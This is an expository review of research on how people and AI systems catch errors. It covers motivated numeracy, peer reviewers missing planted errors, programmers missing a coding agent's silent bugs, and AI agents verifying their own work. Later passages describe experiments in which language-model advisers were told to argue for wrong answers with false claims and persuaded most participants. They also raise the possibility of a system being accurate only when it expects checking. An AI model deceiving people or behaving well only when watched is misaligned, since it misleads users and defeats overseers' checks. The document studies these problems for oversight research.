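Most people take one of two shortcuts. They notice that more users got better than got worse (223 against 75), or that more users than non-users got better (223 against 107). Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts wrongly suggest the cream works. A larger share of users than non-users got worse, so the data support going without it.

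Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on crime instead of rashes, from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. For both topics, the researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the correct answer. Liberal Democrats would presumably prefer to find that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans that it increased crime.

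Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong one of two possible answers, which is worse than chance. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream, where politics made no meaningful difference, but only 57% were right about the gun ban.

To measure polarization, Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much more often people were right about the gun ban when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was 25 percentage points for people who got three numeracy questions right and 45 points for those who got seven right, a difference of 20 points with a margin of error of 16 points.

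Numeracy helped participants mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. In that case, the more numerate participants' advantage over less numerate people with the same politics was 21 points for conservative Republicans and 32 points for liberal Democrats. When the correct answer didn't suit them, the advantage was 3 points and 11 points, with margins of error of 16 and 20. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people stopped at the shortcut if they liked its answer and did the harder calculation if they didn't. The researchers called this rational for the individual, because a voter's opinion on gun control has almost no effect on policy but could make her lose friends.

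People may check selectively because of what they already believe, as well as out of loyalty to a group. Someone with good reason to think that gun bans reduce crime may reasonably look harder at a table that seems to show the opposite, just as a reader looks harder at a proof that all horses are the same colour. The original experiment did not separate what people wanted to be true from what they already believed.

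### Attempts to repeat the result

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel. Kahan had blamed earlier failures to replicate on small, unrepresentative samples, so they first checked with one of the original researchers that this panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and registered their plan in advance. Each participant saw a table on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

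Participants were right about 9 percentage points more often when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also right more often, but their advantage was almost the same whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original study's topic, a suitable answer improved accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate half and by 2 points among the more numerate half. This reverses the original pattern, although the difference between the halves could have been chance. Only taxation showed something like the original pattern, and that could also have been chance.

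Stagnaro and colleagues also tested whether prior beliefs explained the political advantage. Participants were 6 points more likely to be right if the answer matched what they already believed about the policy. The political advantage was still about 8 points after accounting for this, so prior beliefs do not explain most of it.

Stagnaro and colleagues count one success, six failures and three mixed results among earlier attempts by other teams. The success is Nurse and Grant's *I'll See It When I Believe It* (2019), which used an Australian sample and took the risks of climate change as its topic. Stagnaro and colleagues classify Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, but other researchers have described it as a failure.

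Classifying the results is difficult because people disagree about what counts as a replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration policy. They reported reproducing the motivated numeracy effect, but found no greater polarization among the more numerate. Stagnaro and colleagues list this as a failure, which makes sense because greater polarization was the surprising part of the original result. Conversely, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, questions whether a failed attempt by Ballarini and Sloman was a convincing replication, since they were testing a way to reduce bias.

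Even the ordinary political effect doesn't always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 Americans similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other aspects of the pandemic, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* reports surveys in which people with greater cognitive sophistication held fewer false beliefs about the disease. The correlations, from −0.34 to −0.46, are fairly strong for this kind of research, but they don't prove that better reasoning was the cause.

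The best-supported conclusion is that numerate people read such tables more accurately, and that people of all abilities often do somewhat better when the answer suits them. The evidence that greater ability makes political bias worse is now weak. The first experiment may have found a real effect for gun control in 2013, but its margin of error was large and the bigger study found no similar effect.

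### Reasoning with people who disagree

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that these failures are less surprising if reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to judge the arguments others offer. Their theory predicts myside bias, because someone arguing a case benefits from looking for points in its favour. Listeners need to be more demanding, because other people may want to mislead them.

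Trouche and colleagues tested this difference in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. Later, the researchers showed them one of their own answers, along with their argument for it, as if it came from someone else. Among those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. They could therefore see flaws they had missed or ignored when they wrote the argument.

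If the theory is right, a group whose members disagree should reason better than its members do alone. A well-known reasoning test uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

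*Collaborative Reasoning* (Moshman and Geil, 1998) reported that 9% of students working alone solved a problem of this kind, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If groups had succeeded only when at least one member would have found the answer alone, about 38% to 43% of them would have solved it. Discussion must have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

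Once somebody asks "What if there's a vowel behind the 7?", anyone can check the answer to the card problem without having to trust the speaker. Disputes about ancient history or the risks of a new technology can rarely be settled so decisively, and if everyone in a group shares the same mistaken assumption, there may be nobody to question it. The results are therefore encouraging for errors that are hard to find but easy to explain, and they provide little evidence about arguments whose flaw nobody can point to.

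### Meaningless equations

The evidence so far concerns how intelligent people reason. People also have to judge how intelligent a writer or speaker is, often by signs such as technical language, which can be present even when the reasoning is poor.

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to read the abstracts of two real papers and rate the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. At the end of one abstract, chosen at random, Eriksson added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", which had nothing to do with either study. The sentence included an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

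The added sentence raised the average rating by 4.7 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individual results vary). The effect depended on the reader's degree.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average effect of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

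Participants with degrees in mathematics, science or technology seem to have been affected little or not at all. Eriksson also reports no effect for medicine, but that group had only 16 people, so the true average could easily be anywhere from about −5 to +11. Experience of reading research didn't help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

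Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training couldn't evaluate the equation, though he didn't test this directly. Giving credit for it may still have been somewhat reasonable. If careful researchers use equations more often than careless ones, an equation is some evidence of careful work, even to a reader who can't follow it. But the evidence is weak when authors can add an equation without doing the work, as Eriksson did by copying a sentence that contained one.

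### Irrelevant brain scans

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) added irrelevant neuroscience, rather than mathematics, to explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that they have trouble switching to another person's point of view. A bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know, which merely repeats the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans had traced the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which does not explain why it happens.

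The study had 81 novices, 22 students on an introductory neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, so the students' course evidently wasn't enough to protect them. The added neuroscience didn't make the bad explanations more satisfying to the experts, and it made the good ones less satisfying to them.

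Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, tested 430 people online, ranging from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Irrelevant neuroscience again led less expert participants to rate explanations higher, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. But in a separate classroom exercise, where 887 German undergraduates rated explanations of a single finding, irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2.

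People can resist irrelevant neuroscience and still fail to recognise a bad explanation. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants in the online study gave good explanations an average of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Väth and colleagues found no clear evidence that experts separated the two better than other people did, and some experts gave 2 or 3 points to a "bad" explanation that only repeated the result. The study had 84 participants with at least a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for experts.

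Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments with laypeople. Adding neuroscience to an explanation had an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which means that a typical person who read the version with neuroscience would be more impressed than about 60% of those who read it without. The true effect may be smaller, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. The effect was stronger on how satisfied people felt and how well they thought they understood than on how convincing they found the material or what verdict they gave as mock jurors.

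Pictures of brains persuade people less than the text does. Michael, Newman and colleagues ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people after failing to build on an earlier report that such pictures make scientific claims more credible (*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, 2013). When they combined their results with the original data, a picture made almost no difference to credibility. *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (Farah and Hook, 2013), a review of the research, likewise found little support for the idea that brain images have undue influence.

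Features other than neuroscience also make poor explanations appealing. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research showing that people prefer explanations that are longer, mention more causes, or attach an empty label to what they are meant to explain. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* found that length and neuroscience separately improved ratings.

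### The Dr Fox lecture

The best-known demonstration is *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), for which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on game theory in the education of doctors. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on the use of mathematics in human behaviour, and coached him to deliver double talk, invented words and contradictory statements with warmth and humour. Three audiences totalling 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, saw him live or on film and responded mostly favourably in questionnaires.

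The experiment had no comparison lecture with the same delivery and real content, so it cannot show how much the performance added. The audiences weren't experts in game theory, and people who answer a few polite questions about a speaker haven't necessarily accepted what he said. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original film to new groups of students and again got favourable ratings. When asked directly about learning, however, the students said they had enjoyed the lecture but didn't believe they had learned much from it.

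## Experiments that measure how often known errors are caught

The Dr Fox experiment recorded what audiences thought of a meaningless lecture, so it can't show what share of the mistakes they noticed. To measure that, experimenters use material with known errors, which they either planted or found with a reliable test. Many of these experiments include no correct material, so they can't measure false alarms, and checkers who flag too much look more accurate than they are.

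### Peer reviewers

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent 262 peer reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented report of a migraine drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor planted errors. The 203 reviewers who replied missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% of them didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Those who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance had found 17%.

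In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who responded commented on an average of two. The study mainly tested whether reviewers did better if they didn't know who wrote the paper or had to sign their reports, and neither made much difference.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes the largest of these experiments. The researchers sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three altered papers, one after another, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% each time. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 major errors for the first paper, so many reviewers probably found only one or none.

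Reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, a fault in how the trial assigned people to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper pointed out this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject the paper. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss major errors about a study's context. "Major" describes how much an error matters, not how easy it is to see. In the *Annals* experiment, reviewers found major errors more often than minor ones, but they still missed most errors of both kinds.

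In the *BMJ* trial, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, although on average they had found only 2.13 of its nine major errors. One serious error is enough to reject a paper, so reviewers are much better at stopping a paper with many serious errors than at finding the only one in an otherwise good paper. If a reviewer has an independent 29% chance of noticing each error, she will miss all nine only about 5% of the time. She will miss a single error 71% of the time, and three independent reviewers will all miss it 36% of the time.

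The 30% may underestimate what reviewers can catch. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same trial, notes that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. The reviewers also knew that the papers were part of a study, which could have made them more careful or less so.

### What training changed

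After the first paper, one group of *BMJ* reviewers attended a day of training and another received materials to study at home. On the second paper, two to three months later, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Training raised the detection rate from 24% to about 34%. On the third paper, about six months later, the trained groups found 3.37 and 3.18 errors and the untrained group 2.71. After Schroter and colleagues adjusted for each group's performance on the first paper, this last difference could have been due to chance.

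Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper (92% and 84%, compared with 76%). Rejection was the right answer for all three papers, so a course that only made reviewers harsher would have produced the same improvement. The trial would have needed to include a sound paper to distinguish harshness from skill.

A later meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled this trial with three smaller ones from the *Annals* that tried training, mentoring, or feedback from editors. Overall, the interventions had no clear effect on the quality of reviews, though results varied between trials and the margin of error was wide. A one-day course is a small intervention, however, and Schroter and colleagues point to earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in statistics and epidemiology wrote better reviews. But people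 who choose such training may differ from other reviewers in other ways.

### Reading proofs

Most of the errors in these medical papers were faults of method that a reader could look up in a checklist. An error in a mathematical proof may instead lie in how one line follows from another. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates who were deciding whether short proofs were valid. The students spent a larger share of their time on the formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests that they were working out the unstated reason one line led to the next.

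The proof about horses requires this kind of reading, because its error is in how one line follows from another. But eye movements don't reveal what people were thinking, so they can't prove that the extra movement helps readers find errors.

The mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether even a short proof was valid. In a follow-up, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was valid, and about a quarter said it was. Most of that quarter kept their verdict after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so the disagreement came from a different standard for how much a proof may leave out, not simply from overlooking a step.

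An experiment can measure a detection rate only if people agree on what the errors are, and experimenters usually get that agreement by choosing clear errors. Arguments that are flawed because they assume too much therefore tend to be left out, even though a supervisor of AI research may meet them often.

### Errors that seldom occur

All three medical experiments also used papers with far more errors than a journal usually receives. This matters because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

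Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 known breast cancers into the ordinary workload of a screening clinic over several months, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same set of cases in a test session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12% of the cancers. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that people who seldom find a target demand more evidence before reporting one, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

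When errors are rare, people miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. Suppose volunteers search 1,000 pictures for tools. If 500 pictures contain a tool and the volunteers miss 7% of them, they miss 35. If only ten contain a tool and they miss 30%, they miss three. The higher miss rate becomes a problem when people rely on a detection rate measured when errors were common, even though errors are now rare.

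None of these experiments tested reading, and searching a picture is a different task from following an argument. The effect could plausibly occur with arguments too, because both tasks require the checker to decide when to stop looking, but its size could be quite different.

### Wrong answers in place of refusals

A user can easily tell when a system declines to answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. The older models often avoided the question or gave an irrelevant reply. The newer ones were right more often, but they also gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that the older ones had avoided. Volunteers who checked the answers accepted roughly 10% to 40% of the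 wrong ones, depending on the task and its difficulty.

Those models are several generations old, and later results show that the pattern isn't inevitable. In September 2025, alongside *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI published figures for two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, although the two were right about equally often (24% and 22%). The paper argues that models guess because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Developers can change that for short questions, but it is less clear how a system should decline one doubtful step in a long piece of work.

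### Programmers with a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch an AI system's errors when nothing draws attention to them. Thirty-six people who knew the Python programming language each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two, it made an error that caused the supplied checks to fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it made a "silent" error, which passed the checks. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

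Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the error.

| Task | Silent error | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
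| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The last column shows how sure participants were that their final code met every requirement. Their confidence hardly varies, although the share who fixed the error ranges from 8% to 75%. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a silent error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they did fix the error, at 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first half of the session and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second.

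The paper reports that participants readily identified the visible failures, but it doesn't give the rate or their average confidence. It also doesn't report how often they suspected correct code of being wrong, or their average confidence when judging it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people confidently miss silent errors, but weaker evidence of how much worse they do on silent errors than on visible ones.

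Participants checked the code beyond running the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent error. In 23 of these, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own work. Participants produced evidence that could have exposed the error in only 35 tasks. To find that the billing program ignores refunds, for instance, someone has to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total is zero. Testing a cancelled charge would look just as diligent but would not reveal the error.

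In five of the 35 cases, participants produced the evidence but misread it, and in four more they recognized the error but failed to fix it. In the other 34 failures, the participant never produced any revealing evidence. To do better, participants would mostly have needed different tests rather than more tests.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors, with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57%, the 23 intermediate ones 39% and the six beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the error (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though they must have spent part of that time on the repair itself.

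Halfway through, participants saw how their first three programs had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent errors, up from 28%. Practice may explain some of this, but several said in interviews that the results had made them suspicious. Visible failures may briefly have a similar effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. One success may be enough to make people less careful, which would fit the research on rare targets. But the 1 in 11 figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

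In this experiment, two-thirds of the agent's programs were wrong. A programmer whose agent is wrong once in fifty tasks has much less reason to check its work and might catch fewer silent errors than these participants did. However, one participant reported making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, so a programmer might check more carefully when more is at stake.

### Experts who check an AI judge

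*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tests an AI system that watches teaching videos and rates them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy, use of examples and pacing. Because the system gives scores, the researchers could vary how wrong an answer was, whereas silent errors in code are all-or-nothing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos themselves, then saw the system's scores with its reasons and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers had replaced some scores with ones at least two points away. They told the participants that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

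The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, if disagreeing with a false score counts as catching it. They also disagreed with 10% of the scores that were about right.

| Distance of the planted score from the original | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

Larger errors were easier to catch, but experts who had already watched and rated the video still missed a surprising 45% of the four-point errors. Four points is the full length of the scale, so in these cases the system gave the top score to something it had originally rated at the bottom, or the reverse.

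This experiment also measured false alarms, so we can estimate how much an expert's approval tells us about a score. Suppose 20% of an AI judge's scores are badly wrong. An expert passes 56% of the wrong scores and 90% of the right ones, so her approval only lowers the chance that a score is wrong from 20% to about 13%. Her objection raises that chance to about 52%, so objections are worth following up.

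The experts rarely acted on their doubts. They changed their own rating in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of those where the system was about right. This isn't necessarily a failure, since keeping an independent rating is often the correct response to a bad score. But in an office where the AI system's score stands unless someone overrides it, disagreeing privately would not correct the error.

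Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, which weakens the study. The experts' first ratings agreed only moderately, and a single researcher decided the correct scores after reading both the experts' comments and the system's. Some of the "missed" errors may have been scores that an expert thought defensible.

In the same study, the system caught an error in a biology video that all 12 experts had accepted. The video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the division that produces egg and sperm cells, but the copying happens before the division begins. If each expert had had an independent 30% chance of noticing the error, all 12 would have missed it only about 1% of the time. They all missed it because they lacked the same piece of knowledge, and one wrote that they didn't know enough to judge. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would probably not have helped.

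### AI systems that check their own work

If people miss so much, an AI system might check the work instead. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands, such as repairing an incomplete proof or setting up a server. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times. For each attempt, the researchers found the point at which the agent first had a complete answer, recreated the state of the computer at that moment, and ran the task's official test. They could then compare the test result with the results of the agent's own checks. The errors were ones the agents had made themselves, rather than ones planted by the researchers.

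The agents nearly always checked their work. They detected 61% of their wrong answers and passed about 90% of their correct ones. When they flagged an answer as wrong, it was wrong 93% of the time. On average, only 32% of first answers were correct, so even when an agent tested its answer and found no problems, the answer was correct only about 52% of the time on these tasks.

Stronger agents detected a smaller share of their own errors. The four strongest, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, detected 49% to 58%, and the other six detected 63% to 72%. The last column below is each agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors it failed to detect.

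| Agent | First answers that were wrong | Share of those detected | Wrong and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88% | 70% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 49% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 54% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 58% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 50% | 26% |

The share of first answers that were wrong fell by more than a third from the weakest agent to the strongest, but the share that were both wrong and undetected stayed at about a quarter. Nearly all the improvement was in errors that the agents could find themselves. We would expect this if better training removes the easy errors and leaves the subtle ones, but the measurements don't prove it, because the strong agents may also have been failing on harder tasks or checking less carefully. Having a strong agent check a weak agent's answers would help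 to separate these explanations.

The strongest agents still repaired far more of the errors they detected, 68% to 76% compared with 24% for the weakest. By the end of their work, GPT-5.5's answers were right 79% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B's 27%. Some undetected errors must also have disappeared as the agents kept working, since only 21% of GPT-5.5's final answers were wrong. The figures also depend on three language models that marked where each first answer was complete and what the checks had found. On 20 cases that people had corrected by hand, these models got everything right 77% to 87% of the time.

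If an agent misreads its instructions and then checks its own work, it will probably write a test that contains the same misreading, and its answer will pass. A separate checker may not share the mistake, but it has to understand work it didn't produce.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gave AI systems that harder job. Its test set, SPOT, contains 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best system at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them. Only 6% of the problems it reported were on the list, so someone checking its reports would have read about 16 for each known error. The 6% figure probably understates how often o3 was right, because some of the other problems it reported may be real errors that nobody has yet corrected. Systems have improved a great deal since o3, so its score is weak evidence of what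 current ones can find.

Mathematics makes scoring easier. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues used more than 500 hours of expert time to mark individual steps in AI-written solutions to recent competition problems. They then tested whether 29 AI checkers could tell the right steps from the wrong ones. Most of the openly released checkers did much worse than the leading commercial systems. People had to check the difficult proofs themselves before they could measure how well machines check them, and this will become harder as proofs get more difficult.

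### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors should be easier to catch than sincere ones in one respect. Someone who plants an error in a sound paper changes a few sentences, and a reader may notice that they don't fit the rest, whereas an author who makes a sincere mistake will usually write everything else to agree with it. In the *BMJ* trial, some reviewers even discovered that the test papers came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of them assumed that the papers must be good, while others realized that someone had spoiled them and searched harder.

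Experimenters also plant only errors they understand, and may discard the most difficult ones. Dong and colleagues removed 8 of their 34 altered scores because the experts did not clearly agree or because recognizing the error required knowledge from outside the video. The removals were necessary for fair scoring, but their 44% therefore excludes errors like the one about DNA, which the same experts missed every time.

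Planting errors can also make them harder to catch. *Looks Fine to Me* required its silent errors to get past the supplied checks, and chose cases, such as back-to-back classes, that an ordinary example wouldn't include. A coding agent's unprompted errors would include many that anyone could see.

The few measurements with natural errors don't suggest that people catch them more often than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials. In the *BMJ* experiment, reviewers identified about 30% of the major planted errors. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since a missing detail is a different kind of fault from a wrong method, and a reviewer may notice a missing detail but not think it worth mentioning.

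Tests that use natural errors also have a selection problem, because researchers can score a checker only on errors that somebody has already found, through a retraction, a failed test or careful expert review. The hardest errors to find are the least likely to be included, so a checker that catches 90% of the known errors may catch a much smaller share of all errors.

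## Experiments on persuasion and on trust after mistakes

People who can't find the errors in a piece of work may still learn that its author makes many. A manager who can't follow her accountant's calculations will notice if the tax office keeps rejecting them, and can then distrust figures that look fine to her. Several experiments test whether people learn this about AI systems, and how convincing a system becomes when its developers select or train it to persuade.

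### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with the same basic design. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, on which day is it half as big as on day 10? (The answer is day 9, not day 5.) Each question had two possible answers, and students in the first two experiments got only 49% right.

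Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in text conversations of up to five minutes, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations it built up a track record by defending the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

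| Experiment | Participant's own answer | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Sure, correct half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The adviser that had been wrong all four times lost much of its influence but still persuaded 61% of them. The researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance, because participants were so unsure of their answers to these questions. But 61% is still too many, since by the forecasting rule from the entrepreneur example, an adviser with that record has only about a one in six chance of being right the next time.

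Participants in the second experiment never learned the right answers, and the adviser's record made no difference. Because these were different people tested at a different time, the third experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by having the adviser argue for the wrong answer to a final question that participants had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. With feedback, the adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of participants, compared with 21% for the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Each of these groups had only about 50 people, so the bad adviser's apparent advantage without feedback could easily be chance, but there is no sign that its record made it less persuasive.

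The 67% who gave up a correct answer for a wrong one had good reason to trust their adviser. It had just been right four times, including twice when it disagreed with them. Across the experiments, even the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time. An adviser that is nearly always right will do most of its damage when people sensibly trust it on a question it gets wrong.

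The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. Participants finally chose the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of those with a person. When they disagreed with the adviser in the first conversation, the AI persuaded them 83% of the time and human advisers 50% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advice starts high and that people mostly lose it after confirmed mistakes, rather than building it up as the adviser gets answers right.

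### Rejecting a claim without distrusting its source

Participants who received no feedback resisted some false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI adviser disagreed with them, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had heard four false answers were just as ready to believe the adviser at the end as those who had heard four true ones. In the second experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7) but still followed its advice 89% of the time.

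Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The design made that conclusion unusually hard to reach, because every adviser agreed with the participant in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two. Participants therefore couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones by counting disagreements. Outside the laboratory, people often could. Someone who is right about 80% of such questions would disagree with an always-wrong adviser 80% of the time, and with an always-right one only 20% of the time. But this works only for people who already know the subject fairly well, and people often consult an AI system because they lack that knowledge.

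Feedback turned subtle errors into obvious ones. Without it, participants who missed an error had no reason to trust the adviser less, so they trusted the adviser just as much on the next question. This supports the argument that obvious errors can serve as warnings. It also suggests that suspecting a mistake isn't enough of a warning, and that people may need someone to confirm it.

Even with feedback, participants couldn't tell why the adviser kept getting things wrong. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong adviser thought it was about equally likely to be making honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and to have been told to argue for wrong answers (5.9). The difference matters for oversight because a system that lacks knowledge of physics may still be reliable about history, but one that is trying to mislead may be right whenever it expects someone to check.

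### How much it helps to be right

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, when participants disagreed with an AI adviser, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong. These figures combine the conversations in which the adviser's record gave no clue to whether its answer was true: every participant's first conversation and, except in the third experiment, the last one. If true claims had been much easier to defend than false ones, people could have relied on discussion to expose bad advice.

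The advantage grew with participants' confidence in their own answers, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. Nearly all of it came from people who were sure and correct becoming harder to persuade. The advantage also required a conversation. When the adviser only stated its answer in one line, participants in the third experiment who received no feedback accepted 25% of the true answers they disagreed with and 32% of the false ones.

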